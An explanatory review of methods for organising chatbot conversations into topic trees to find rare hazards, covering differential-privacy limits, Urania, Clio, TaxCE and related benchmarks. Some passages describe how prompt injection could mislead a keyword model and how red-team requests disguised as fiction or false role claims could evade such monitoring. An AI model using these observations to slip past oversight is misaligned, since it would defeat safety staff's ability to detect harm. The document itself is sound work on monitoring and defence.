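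This weakens the guarantee for frequent users. If δ is 0, the limit for a person with m conversations is e^(mε). With ε at 1, that is 2.7 for someone with one conversation and about 22,000 for someone with ten. Razeghi (2026) also points out, in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, that Urania has no per-user limit that holds regardless of how many conversations a user has.

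### How Urania writes a label

Urania summarizes and embeds each conversation much as Clio does, with the same embedding network. The later steps differ.

1. Clustering. A private version of k-means finds the cluster centers, using noise to limit the influence of any one conversation.
2. Sizes. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters that fall below a threshold.
3. Keywords. A model reads a sample of summaries from the cluster and picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the most frequent ones.
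4. Labels. Another model writes the label from these keywords alone.

The last model never reads a conversation, so instructions planted in one can't reach it. They could still mislead the model that picks keywords, but each conversation can add at most five keywords, all from the list.

The keyword list can also come from the private conversations. In one version, a model suggests three to five keywords per conversation, and a noisy threshold removes rare ones. A model then cuts the remaining several thousand to about 200, using a prompt that favors common and representative words. Liu and colleagues also tried a list based on WildChat, which needs no privacy budget because its conversations are public.

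A fixed vocabulary can hide a hazard even without noise. Suppose 40 conversations about a partner who controls the user's money form their own cluster. If the vocabulary contains "relationships", "finance" and "advice" but nothing about abuse or control, the label will probably be something like "Financial advice for couples". In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, and Urania's label was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". They suggest that the vocabulary may not have included "Russian".

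### What the tests found

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of about a million conversations, using Gemini 2.0 Flash. They extracted topics from both sets of cluster summaries and measured how many of the simplified Clio's topics Urania also captured. Each total budget below includes 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

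| Privacy setting | ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Topics captured | Judge preferred Urania's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% | 62% |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% | 65% |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% | 69% |
| High | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% | 64% |
| No noise | – | – | – | 91% | – |

Private k-means was a major cause of the losses. With a smaller privacy budget, it finds fewer usable centers, and some are so badly placed that no conversations are assigned to them. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low privacy setting to 300 at the high one, so the average cluster held about 12 times as many conversations.

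Between the very low and low settings, the number of clusters fell by 11%, but the share of topics captured fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, though they can't tell which. Unusual conversations seem most likely to be left out, since there are few similar ones for a cluster center to form around.

Urania looks much better in the last column, where a language model compared the two systems' summaries for sampled conversations and usually preferred Urania's. Knop and Liu suggest that relying on frequent keywords makes the summaries more concise and focused. But when a model scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. The model may also have rewarded broad summaries for sounding comprehensive, and Liu and colleagues recommend using human raters as well. An analyst looking for hazards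 would much prefer the simplified Clio's label for the Russian example, "Russian Language Support and Communication".

The evidence for better privacy also varies in quality. Liu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell if one sensitive conversation was among 100 artificial ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attacker scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. With only 200 runs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

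The attack by Annamalai and colleagues is a harder test. They ran it on a simplified Urania with 1,000 conversations and five known symptoms.

| Models in the system | Guessing alone | Urania, ε = 25 | Urania, ε = 50 | Clio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 50% | 47% | 53% | 63% |
| Qwen | 50% | 48% | 83% | 93% |

At ε = 25, the formula would allow an enormous change in probability, but the attack did no better than guessing. So a large budget can protect well against a particular attack, although it guarantees little protection against others. Annamalai and colleagues also put every disease in the keyword list. Without those names, the labels would probably reveal less about the target, but they would also be less useful for finding medical hazards.

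### How many cases a hazard needs

The definition of differential privacy gives a minimum number of conversations that no algorithm can avoid. Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance of producing a label about a certain hazard when no conversation involves it. An analyst wants this chance to be at least 90% when m conversations do. If δ is 0, the guarantee requires

0.9 ≤ e^(mε) × 0.001

so mε must be at least ln 900, or about 6.8.

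| ε | Minimum number of conversations |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 69 |
| 0.04 | 171 |

A better language model can't lower these numbers, because they follow from the guarantee. If the guarantee covers people instead of conversations, m is the number of people. A hazard that appears in only one account then can't reliably appear in the output, even if that account has 500 conversations about it. With ε at 1, the account could raise the hazard's chance of getting a label from 0.1% to at most 0.27%.

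Urania protects each conversation individually, so 500 conversations from one account could in principle produce a visible cluster. An isolated conversation can't reliably produce one, however serious it is.

Actual methods need more examples than the minimum. When Urania builds its keyword list privately, it adds noise to each keyword's count and keeps the keyword only if the result is above a threshold:

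τ = (1/ε′) · ln( (e^ε′ + 2δ′ − 1) / ((e^ε′ + 1)δ′) ), rounded up

Here ε′ is the budget and δ′ is δ, each divided by the number of keywords a conversation can contribute. With ε at 1, δ at 0.00001 and five keywords per conversation, the threshold is 55.

| Conversations with the keyword | Chance of keeping it |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 in 600,000 |
| 10 | About 1 in 21,000 |
| 30 | 0.3% |
| 50 | 17% |
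| 60 | 80% |
| 100 | More than 99.9% |

The keyword must then be among the 200 that are kept and rank high enough within its cluster. At the high privacy setting, the noise would typically give at least one of 200 unused keywords a count of about 23, so a hazard keyword that a model picked for ten conversations in the cluster could easily rank below a word that it picked for none. At the very low setting, the highest count from noise alone would be about 5, and the hazard keyword would probably rank above the unused words.

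*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Google researchers, describes a method that avoids private k-means. A model extracts keywords from each conversation, and a noisy threshold removes the rare ones. A model then writes categories from the remaining keywords and their frequencies, assigns the conversations to them, and repeats the process within each category. The privacy guarantee can cover people instead of conversations.

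Cohen and colleagues found that Calliope beat Urania overall, especially with small privacy budgets. When the threshold removes every keyword, the model writes categories from its own knowledge, which they consider a sensible fallback. The tree may then look complete without containing anything learned from the conversations. Urania's obviously poor clusters might be safer for someone looking for unlisted hazards, because they make the method's failure visible.

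### Urania on Gemini conversations

Google has also used Urania on real traffic. Pravilov's June 2026 conference talk, *A DP Framework for Gaining Insights into AI Chatbot Use*, covered its practical applications and operational challenges. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM...* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg et al., November 2026) reports results from 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. It describes about 800 clusters, with a total ε of at most 0.04 and a δ of 0. The guarantee again covers one conversation.

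This budget is less than a hundredth of the one in Liu and colleagues' high privacy setting, but some of the labels are very specific, such as "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores". Clusters average roughly 2,500 conversations, so a popular activity can stand out clearly from the noise.

Random sampling probably also helps keep the budget low, because a conversation that is unlikely to be in the sample is unlikely to affect the result. If each conversation has a chance q of selection, a budget of ε for the sample becomes ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) for the whole collection. When q is 1 in 1,000, a budget of 3.7 shrinks to about 0.04. But at that rate, if a hazard appears in 500 conversations, the sample would include an average of only 0.5 of them.

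Tucker-Ray and colleagues made other choices that would hide hazards. They dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, as well as conversations that didn't fit any of their categories. From the recreational clusters, they kept only those that matched trends they already knew from the press, social media and blogs. These choices suit a study of popular uses, but together they remove most of what a search for unlisted hazards would examine. The study therefore shows that strict privacy can preserve detailed labels for common behavior, but it offers no evidence about rare harms.

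### Separate runs for safety staff

A company could publish differentially private results and let a few authorized staff run separate safety searches without added noise. Those staff could then notice a hazard even in a single account. Anthropic already makes a similar distinction by skipping Clio's size limits and audit in its safety runs.

In return, users would lose the mathematical limit on what the company's staff can learn about them. Their privacy would depend instead on access controls, retention rules and the conduct of the people with access. Some data may be too sensitive even with those safeguards. Tucker-Ray and colleagues say they could not have done their study if it had required analyzing users' images directly.

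Outsiders could no longer check the company's findings. If a published tree contains no cluster about a new harm, readers can't tell whether the staff found nothing, found something and kept it confidential, or never searched. Giving independent auditors access to the restricted runs would help, but would also expose private conversations to more people.

If a company announces a new hazard that a safety run found through one account, the privacy guarantee doesn't cover the announcement, because its content depends on that account. A general description of the hazard might identify nobody, but someone would have to judge that without a mathematical limit to rely on.

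Razeghi's method, DP-SPIN, could help measure a hazard once it has been described. It estimates how often fixed categories occur and can limit each person's total contribution, so the privacy guarantee can cover each person. It can't discover new categories, and the category descriptions must come from public or separate data unless the company uses some of its privacy budget on them. For example, a safety team could describe a hazard found in red-team attacks, then use DP-SPIN to estimate how common it is among ordinary users, provided it affects enough people to stand out from the noise.

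## Newer systems that check the tree

Clio renames each parent category after assigning clusters to it, and TnT-LLM reviews its categories at the end. Neither checks whether a reader who starts at the top of the tree would find the right cluster. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 add checks like this, but they were tested on reviews, research papers and forum posts rather than chatbot conversations.

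### Good clusters in a bad tree

Even if a labelling model has grouped and named every base cluster correctly, the tree above them can go wrong in at least four ways.

- A child has the wrong parent. For example, a cluster about violence from a partner goes under "Creative writing" because many of the users asked for poems.
- Siblings differ in generality. If "Health" sits beside "Ibuprofen doses for toddlers", a reader can't tell whether "Health" also covers children's medicines.
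- The same category appears twice, as sometimes happens in GoalEx. A hazard with 40 conversations then looks like two hazards with 20 each.
- A parent is too vague to guide anyone. "Help with personal matters" could contain almost anything.

*SC-Taxo* gives an example of how a bad branch can arise. A model was sorting papers about supervised learning, and one abstract described a standard algorithm as a "mathematical concept". The model created a category called "Mathematical Concepts" at a level of the tree that should have contained only kinds of algorithm.

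Researchers often use a language model to look for these faults. In *LITE* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a model evaluates a taxonomy from the top down, one small piece at a time. According to *ReLTEx* (2026), which uses LITE, the model judges whether each concept is clear, whether each child follows logically from its parent, and whether siblings overlap. *TaxoAdapt* (2025) scores path granularity, which is 1 if each category on a path is more specific than the one above it and 0 otherwise. It also scores sibling coherence, meaning that siblings are equally specific. *Beyond True or False* (2025) includes a test for categories that overlap anywhere in the tree.

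People agree only moderately about such questions. When Nakashima and colleagues had two people rate 11 taxonomies on 12 criteria, the raters' agreement was 0.588, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Ratings from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 matched the people's ratings about as closely as the two people's ratings matched each other, but ratings from Llama and Mistral models matched them much less closely.

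### How TaxCE builds and checks a tree

In August 2026, Mukku, Nanda and Pyati (2026), in *TaxCE*, described a system from Amazon for organizing customer feedback. It has six stages.

1. Extract. A small model picks out each separate point in a text and adds a short description of what the writer meant.
2. Group. HDBSCAN groups the points by their embeddings.
3. Find concepts. A larger model splits each group into distinct concepts, usually up to five, and merges concepts that came up in more than one group.
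4. Write the leaves. The model turns the concepts into the lowest-level categories, with definitions and examples.
5. Build and check the tree. The model groups the leaves under broader headings, repeats this up to the top, and then checks every path from the top to a leaf.
6. Refine. If the leaves score too low on any of three measures, the system changes the grouping and rebuilds the tree.

The extraction stage lets a single text contribute to several categories, which Clio does not allow. A review that praises a tablet's screen but complains about its battery and cable yields three points. A tenant's request for new locks could yield one point about a letter and another about a violent former partner.

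The third stage helps with mixed clusters. One group contained 847 remarks about battery life. The model produced one or two broad topics such as "battery issues" when it named such a group directly, but when it looked for concepts first, it separated batteries that run down within hours from those that fail after a few months. The same step might separate violence from ordinary arguments in a cluster about relationships.

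Other parts of TaxCE's design make rare or subtle material harder to find. The extracting model must use only what the writer states explicitly, so it would probably miss a hint of abuse. Each concept needs a minimum number of supporting remarks. TaxCE also assigns to the nearest group any points that HDBSCAN leaves ungrouped. The top-level names must be "abstract, neutral, and holistic", whereas Clio's prompts slightly favor clusters that describe harm.

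In the path check, the model receives the paths and a sample of the original texts. It checks whether each step down narrows the topic sensibly and whether at least one sampled text supports the path. The system restructures paths that fail and occasionally removes one.

One path that passed runs from "battery and power systems" through "charging problems" to "rapid charging performance". The last category fits its parent by subject, but it contains praise. The name "charging problems" is therefore misleading, and a count of the texts under it would include satisfied customers.

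The test for support could also remove a real hazard from the tree. If a harm appears in one text out of 10,000 and the model sees a random 1,000, the sample has only about a 10% chance of including an example. Searching the whole collection for support, as GoalEx does for its descriptions, would avoid this problem.

Mukku and colleagues don't say how many paths failed, and they never ran TaxCE without the path check, so its benefit is unknown.

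### What TaxCE's scores measure

Mukku and colleagues tested TaxCE on three public collections.

| Collection | Texts | Top categories | Middle categories | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipkart product reviews | About 194,000 | 18 | More than 120 | More than 1,800 |
| Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | About 4 million | 12 | 65 | More than 450 |
| AskUbuntu technical questions | About 167,000 | 8 | 35 | More than 180 |

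Their three measures use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

- Exclusivity = 100 × (1 − the average similarity between all pairs of leaves)
- Exhaustivity = the percentage of extracted points whose similarity to at least one leaf is 0.65 or more
- Granularity = 100 × the average similarity between each point and its closest leaf

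They used these measures to compare four clustering algorithms. The silhouette score in the next table measures how much closer points are to their own group than to the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Algorithm | Exclusivity | Exhaustivity | Granularity | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN | 85.8 | 77.9 | 76.1 | 0.34 |
| K-means (a version for directions) | 84.5 | 76.8 | 75.1 | 0.32 |
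| DBSCAN (a simpler relative of HDBSCAN) | 83.1 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 0.29 |
| Agglomerative | 81.5 | 73.8 | 72.1 | 0.27 |

K-means came within about a point of HDBSCAN on all three measures, which supports Clio's choice of algorithm. Agglomerative clustering was about four points behind because it produced some very large groups and many groups with a single member. Mukku and colleagues consider the single-member groups a drawback, but someone looking for unlisted hazards might want to read them.

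On the Flipkart reviews, TaxCE scored 85.7 for exclusivity, 78.3 for exhaustivity and 76.1 for granularity. A simpler method, in which the same model directly named the clusters produced by HDBSCAN, scored 74.1, 58.4 and 60.7.

These gaps probably overstate TaxCE's advantage. Adding a leaf can never lower exhaustivity or granularity, so TaxCE benefits greatly from having more than 1,800 leaves. Two of the older topic models in the comparison had only 50. Mukku and colleagues also took the reference points from TaxCE's extraction stage. They argue that this is fair because the extraction happens before any tree exists. But TaxCE builds its leaves from those points, while the other methods start from the original texts.

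The three measures also barely test the tree, because they depend only on the leaves. Moving every leaf to a random parent would leave the scores unchanged. Exclusivity is a poor test even for duplicate leaves. If 1,800 leaves were 900 categories that each appeared twice, only 900 of the 1,619,100 pairs would be exact copies, and exclusivity would fall by about 0.05 points.

The exhaustivity target is also a problem for finding hazards, because refinement can stop once 75% of the concepts are covered. Mukku and colleagues chose that level partly because capturing extremely rare concepts brings diminishing returns. The system also corrects low exclusivity first, by making fewer groups. In one test on Flipkart, raising exclusivity reduced exhaustivity from 78.3 to 71.8.

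### Finding a way down

Three people rated how easy the trees were to navigate on a scale from 1 to 5. TaxCE received 4.3, the simpler clustering method 3.3, and BERTopic, a topic model based on embeddings, 1.9. The raters agreed well, with a kappa of 0.74. BERTopic's low score is unsurprising, since it produced a flat list.

Mukku and colleagues chose three levels. A reader of their Flipkart tree chooses among 18 headings, then about 7, then about 15. With only two levels, the reader would face more than 120 headings at the start. A fourth level added headings without clear boundaries, and a fifth made them broader still. Mukku and colleagues report that raters preferred three levels but give no scores for the alternatives.

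The ratings reflect people's impressions, since nobody had to find anything in the tree, and no language model took part. A more direct test would be to give people or models a description of a conversation and count how often they reach its leaf from the top of the tree. Some of the descriptions could involve rare harms, to check whether the headings lead to them.

### Aligning headings in three directions

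SC-Taxo, published in May 2026, checks each heading against its neighbors while building the tree. It starts with two trees of research papers. A clustering algorithm makes one with unnamed groups, and a language model makes the other from technical concepts in the abstracts. SC-Taxo then combines the two trees over four rounds.

1. Test the concepts. A concept survives only if its papers are concentrated in particular clusters.
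2. Name the clusters. Each cluster takes its most representative surviving concept as a heading.
3. Align parents and children. The model rewrites each heading after seeing the tree's overall title, the parent's heading and the papers below, so the result should fit in both directions.
4. Align siblings. The model sees the existing siblings and suggests missing ones that are equally specific and don't overlap with them.

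A final step removes duplicates and low-scoring concepts.

The first round is meant to catch concepts that the model invented, but it could also discard a real hazard. Mentions of a violent partner might be spread over clusters about letters, poems and housing, which would make the concept look invented. The final step has a similar risk because a concept's score depends partly on how many papers it covers.

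The fourth round is more promising. In a tree about making language models smaller, it added a missing method for designing networks automatically. A model shown the sibling categories "Scams" and "Weapons" might suggest adding "Secretly tracking a partner". The suggestion could come entirely from the model's general knowledge, so an analyst would still have to look for examples in the texts.

### Grouping by several aspects at once

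Clio needs a separate run for each facet question. The method in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Taxonomy Generation for Scientific Papers via LLM-Guided Multi-Aspect Clustering* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) handles several questions at once. GPT-4o reads the titles of the papers in a category and proposes aspects, such as the research problem or the method. A smaller model summarizes every paper for each aspect. The system then embeds the summaries, and a mixture model divides them into four clusters per aspect, giving each paper a probability of belonging to each cluster.

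The program then chooses four clusters in total, possibly from different aspects, as the subcategories. It picks the set S that maximizes

Σ_d max_{c ∈ S} p(d, c)

where p(d, c) is the probability that paper d belongs to cluster c. Each paper goes to its most probable cluster in S, and the whole procedure repeats inside every subcategory, down to three levels.

Four invented conversations show how the choice works, with two clusters for the task and two for danger to the user.

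| Conversation | Letter | Poem | Violence | No danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter asking for new locks because of a violent former partner | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Letter about a noisy boiler | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Poem about being afraid of a partner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Poem about autumn | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With room for two clusters, "Letter" and "Poem" give the highest total, 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 3.5. "Violence" and "No danger" give 3.3, and every mixed pair gives 3.0 or less. Adding "Violence" as a third cluster leaves the total at 3.5, because every conversation already has a better match. The tree would therefore not show danger, even though the method considered it. As in GoalEx, a category adds little if ordinary categories already cover its texts.

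### The results on research papers

Zhu and colleagues compared their method with TnT-LLM and GoalEx on 156 taxonomies that experts made for computer science survey papers. On average, each taxonomy contains about 74 papers and 25 categories. They scored the methods on five measures, each out of 100.

- Normalized mutual information (NMI) measures how much a paper's generated category reveals about its expert category.
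- The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures agreement between the groupings beyond chance.
- Purity is the share of papers that belong to the most common expert category in their group. Many tiny groups can make it high.
- Catalogue edit distance similarity (CEDS) counts the changes needed to turn one tree into the other, adjusted for size. Identical trees score 100.
- Heading soft recall (HSR) measures how many expert headings have an approximate match in the generated tree. Longer trees tend to score higher.

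SC-Taxo's results come from its own paper, which uses the same benchmark but doesn't report ARI.

| Method | NMI | ARI | Purity | CEDS | HSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TnT-LLM | 51.6 | 2.3 | 57.6 | 19.1 | 69.9 |
| GoalEx | 46.7 | 8.8 | 47.6 | 23.2 | 70.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 60.1 | 19.1 | 62.2 | 23.8 | 74.5 |
| SC-Taxo | 50.2 | – | 64.8 | 28.7 | 75.3 |

The multi-aspect method was clearly better than TnT-LLM and GoalEx at grouping papers, but its tree was only slightly closer to the experts' than GoalEx's was. TnT-LLM had higher purity but a lower ARI than GoalEx, perhaps because it produced 1.5 times as many categories as the experts, while GoalEx produced the same number as them.

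SC-Taxo improved the tree most. With clustering alone, it had a purity of 63.7 and a CEDS of 23.7, so the later rounds changed the headings and nesting far more than the grouping of papers. Removing the sibling round lowered CEDS from 28.7 to 24.7. Even 28.7 is far from a match, though some of the difference may be harmless because there can be several sensible ways to arrange the same papers.

The last column is less reliable. *SC-Taxo* defines HSR as "Hierarchical Structure Retention", which measures whether pairs of papers keep their common ancestors at the right depth. But its figures for the older methods are identical to those Zhu and colleagues reported for heading soft recall. Either the definition is wrong or the column mixes two measures, so SC-Taxo's lead of 0.8 points is weak evidence of an improvement.

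*SC-Taxo* also reports a test on 59 Chinese papers, in which its method had a CEDS of 29.8, compared with 20.6 for the multi-aspect method and 14.8 for GoalEx. The test covered only one taxonomy, though, and the multi-aspect method again did much better on NMI.

Three doctoral students and three language models rated 25 of the English taxonomies from 1 to 100. For structure, the multi-aspect method averaged 59.6, GoalEx 57.0 and TnT-LLM 48.1. The students agreed only weakly with each other (kappa 0.31) and with the models (0.24), so the small lead over GoalEx is weak evidence that the multi-aspect method produces better structure.

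Zhu and colleagues also mixed in unrelated papers, up to 30% of the total. Their method's scores hardly changed, while TnT-LLM's moved up and down. For hazard finding, it matters more whether the unrelated papers got their own category. Zhu and colleagues suggest this can happen but don't measure how often.

### When every part looks right

Checking a tree piece by piece can miss faults in the whole. In *From Plausible Hierarchies to Useful Taxonomies* (October 2026), Chellingi, G and Bagal used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5.6 Sol to build trees from customer feedback. They compared these with trees already in commercial use. The table shows the results for the smaller of two collections, which has 1,940 records.

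| Measure | Tree in use | Codex, run 1 | Codex, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent–child links that a model accepted | 94% | 100% | 92% |
| Leaves that repeat the full name of a category above | 13.9% | 97.7% | 100% |
| Records in more than one top-level branch | 19.8% | 49.8% | 76.4% |
| Categories with more than one parent | 48 | 0 | 0 |

In the second Codex tree, all 158 categories at one level had exactly one child, so a reader who opened one had nothing to choose between. A model that examines one link at a time can't detect this pattern. TaxCE's model also judges each path separately, so its instructions don't include a check for branches that repeat each other.

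Records that appear in several branches are a problem for a company that assigns each branch to a different team. They may be useful for hazards, because an analyst gets more than one chance to find a conversation. Giving a category several parents, which isn't possible in Clio, has a similar benefit without creating copies.

The comparison favors the trees in use because their builders designed similar checks into the process. Codex's instructions also included a rule against duplication, which may partly explain why no category had two parents. Chellingi and colleagues did not test whether better scores helped people do their work.

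### Whether refined trees help classifiers

A tree can also be judged by how well a classifier learns to use it. In *Hierarchical Text Classification with LLM-Refined Taxonomies* (January 2026), Golde, Jedema and colleagues had older Claude models rename, move and merge categories in three human-made taxonomies, then trained the same small classifier on the original and revised versions. These are the best macro F1 scores for each.

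| Texts | Human-made | Model-refined |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews | 0.457 | 0.475 |
| Book descriptions | 0.583 | 0.612 |
| Scientific abstracts | 0.785 | 0.802 |

The gains were consistent but small. On average, they were about the same size whether the classifier saw only a category's own name or its full path. In the embeddings, children were harder to match with their parents in the refined trees. Golde and colleagues did not ask people to judge the changes. The method starts from an existing taxonomy and creates no new leaves, so it could make a known hazard easier to track but would not reveal a new one.

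### From papers and reviews to conversations

Research papers are an easy case in some ways, because their abstracts state their subject and the average category in the benchmark's trees holds about three papers, or 4% of the collection. A hazard that appears in one conversation out of 10,000 is 400 times rarer. Reviews are closer to conversations in length and tone, but a dissatisfied customer usually states the complaint openly. Mukku and colleagues did not test chat transcripts, but they expect scores on them to be two or three points lower. Their estimate is for ordinary feedback, where few people have a reason to hide what they mean.

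Of these systems, *EvoTaxo* (Li, Ma and Ye, 2026) uses the material closest to conversations. It builds trees from Reddit posts about opiates and US immigration raids. For each post, a model either picks an existing category or proposes a change to the tree. At the end of each period, such as a year, HDBSCAN groups similar proposals, and a model decides which to accept. Proposals without enough support can stay for a later period.

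This could help with a weakness of TnT-LLM, whose model never sees earlier summaries again. If one post per batch describes the same new harm and the model proposes a category each time, the proposals can accumulate to ten, the minimum for HDBSCAN to form a group. A second grouping also takes the proposals' dates into account, which makes a sudden burst of posts easier to notice. Without this step, the share of posts about opiates that fitted no category rose from 22% to 50%.

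On 15,846 posts about opiates, EvoTaxo scored 4.68 out of 5 for path granularity and TnT-LLM scored 3.04, but TnT-LLM had produced a flat list, so it had no real paths to judge. The gap was much smaller on whether siblings were clearly distinct, at 3.40 to 3.00. GPT-4o-mini both built the trees and rated them. Li and colleagues kept only posts that exchanged opinions, which removed requests for advice, the posts most like messages to a chatbot.

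None of these experiments used red-team attacks. TaxCE's merging step should handle near-copies well, and its extraction stage might separate a harmful request from the story around it. But an attacker may disguise the request so well that the extracting model records only the story. The conversation would then pass every later check and be filed under fiction.

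## How the designs compare for finding hazards

No published experiment appears to have compared how well Clio, TnT-LLM and GoalEx find a rare hazard in the same conversations. A small invented example and some arithmetic can show where each design would probably miss one.

### Twelve attacks sorted by hand

The twelve red-team summaries below and their results are invented for illustration, and a real model could choose differently at any point. Suppose the analysts' list of harms covers fraud, break-ins and harassment. Summary 7 fits none of these, because it describes someone who wants a chatbot to draw a lonely man away from his friends.

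| | Request | Disguise | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fake bank warning | For a novel | Fraud |
| 2 | How to switch off a shop's alarm | User poses as a police officer | Break-in |
| 3 | A cruel rumor about a coworker | None | Harassment |
| 4 | A fake prize letter | None | Fraud |
| 5 | A fake charity appeal | User poses as a fraud trainer | Fraud |
| 6 | How to open a neighbor's front door | For a film | Break-in |
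| 7 | Friendly chatbot messages that make a lonely widower stop seeing his friends | For a novel | Not on the list |
| 8 | A threatening note to a tenant | User poses as a lawyer | Harassment |
| 9 | How to get into someone else's car | None | Break-in |
| 10 | A false invoice | User poses as an auditor | Fraud |
| 11 | Insults for a classmate | For a play | Harassment |
| 12 | How to get past a museum guard | For a novel | Break-in |

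Each system may use three top-level categories. For Clio, the analyst asks the published question about the user's overall request and sets k to 5. The fake letters and notices would probably form one cluster. In numbers 7 and 11, the user asks for lines that a fictional character will say or send, so these two could easily form another. Claude then has to choose a name that fits both, such as "Write dialogue and messages for fictional characters". The name contains nothing harmful, so the cluster goes under a heading about fiction.

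TnT-LLM gets the goal of describing the harm each user wants, and reads the summaries in batches of four. The first batch contains fraud, a break-in and harassment, which take up all three categories. Number 7 is in the second batch, when the model can't add a category, so it probably broadens an existing one to "Harassment and manipulation". This result depends on the order of the summaries. If number 7 had been in the first batch instead of number 3, manipulation could have had its own category and harassment would have come in the second batch.

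GoalEx gets the same goal. Suppose its model proposes five descriptions.

| | Candidate description | True of |
|---|---|---|
| A | Tries to get money by deception | 1, 4, 5, 10 |
| B | Tries to get past a lock, alarm or guard | 2, 6, 9, 12 |
| C | Threatens or humiliates someone | 3, 8, 11 |
| D | Tries to cut someone off from friends | 7 |
| E | Exploits someone's trust | 1, 4, 5, 7, 10 |

A, B and C together miss number 7, so their loss is 1. B, C and E cover every summary exactly once, so their loss is 0 and the program selects them. It therefore chooses the vaguer E over D, which is accurate and specific. With room for a fourth category, the best selection would be A, B, C and D, also with a loss of 0, and the new hazard would have its own label. If the model had never proposed E, number 7 would have been the only uncovered summary, which would help someone looking for it almost as much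 as a separate label.

These are the likely trees. GoalEx has only one level because it doesn't divide categories of 20 texts or fewer.

| System | Top level | Lower level | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio | Write deceptive or hostile messages | Write fake letters and notices to get money | 1, 4, 5, 10 |
| | | Write threats and rumors | 3, 8 |
| | Get past locks, alarms and guards | Get into shops and cars | 2, 9 |
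| | | Plan break-ins for films and novels | 6, 12 |
| | Write for fictional characters | Write dialogue and messages for fictional characters | **7**, 11 |
| TnT-LLM | Fraud | Fake letters and appeals | 1, 4, 5 |
| | | False invoices | 10 |
| | Break-ins | Buildings | 2, 6, 12 |
| | | Vehicles | 9 |
| | Harassment and manipulation | Threats, insults and rumors | 3, 8, 11 |
| | | Emotional manipulation | **7** |
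| GoalEx | Exploits someone's trust | – | 1, 4, 5, **7**, 10 |
| | Tries to get past a lock, alarm or guard | – | 2, 6, 9, 12 |
| | Threatens or humiliates someone | – | 3, 8, 11 |

TnT-LLM comes closest, but only because the category it divides holds four texts, so a single one is hard to overlook. The example also puts Clio at a disadvantage, because its question was about requests while the other two systems had a goal about harm. None of the trees has a label that mentions isolation or chatbots, so an analyst would have to open the right category to learn what is new about number 7.

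### Eight conversations in 100,000

A rare hazard would appear in far fewer than one in twelve texts. For example, 8 of 100,000 conversations might involve the same unlisted harm.

If TnT-LLM writes its categories from about 5,755 conversations, as in the experiment by Wan and colleagues, the chance that this sample contains at least one of the eight is

1 − (1 − 0.05755)^8 ≈ 38%

The chance that the sample contains two or more is about 7%, and the chance that the model ever reads two of them in the same batch of 200 is about 0.3%. Wan and colleagues found that roughly 10,000 conversations were enough for a good taxonomy of up to 100 labels. A sample of that size would raise the 38% chance to 57%, and a 95% chance would take about 31,000 conversations.

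A sample can be large enough to produce a stable upper level but too small to contain the rare cases. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured this with 3,211 failed runs by teams of AI agents, sorted under 6 parent categories, 11 child categories and 26 leaves. Random samples of 50 runs included every parent and child category but only 80.8% of the leaves. Samples of 500 included 95.4%, and samples of 2,000 still missed a few. Sycophancy and misread tool output were among the slowest to appear. These figures measure only whether a sample contained examples of existing labels, so a model that had to invent the labels would probably do worse.

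Finding nothing in the sample is therefore weak evidence. If 5,755 random conversations contain no example of a harm, the analysts can be 95% confident only that it occurs in fewer than about 52 of every 100,000 conversations. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a method for putting an upper limit on the probability of failures that tests have not yet revealed. In simulations, these limits held at least 95% of the time, including with a taxonomy that a language model had helped to build. But they depend on a person or system recognizing a new failure as new.

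Clio summarizes all 100,000 conversations, so sampling is a smaller problem. Anthropic does not disclose its value of k, but the cost estimate by Tamkin and colleagues assumes 1,000 clusters of 100 conversations each. If all eight conversations are in one cluster, the 50 summaries Claude reads from it include at least one of them 99.7% of the time.

| Where the eight conversations are | Chance that Claude reads at least one | What Claude reads on average |
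|---|---|---|
| All in one cluster of 100 | 99.7% | 4 among 50 summaries |
| One in each of eight clusters of 100 | 99.6% | 1 among 50 summaries, in four of the clusters |
| All in one cluster of 10 | 100% | 8 among 10 summaries |

The probability of reading an example is almost the same in the first two rows, although the eight conversations are together in one and scattered in the other. It is therefore a poor measure of the chance of finding the hazard. Even in the first row, at most 8 of the 50 summaries can involve the hazard, and the prompt requires a name that reflects most of them. The hazard is slightly more likely to appear in the two-sentence description, because Claude has to summarize all the statements there.

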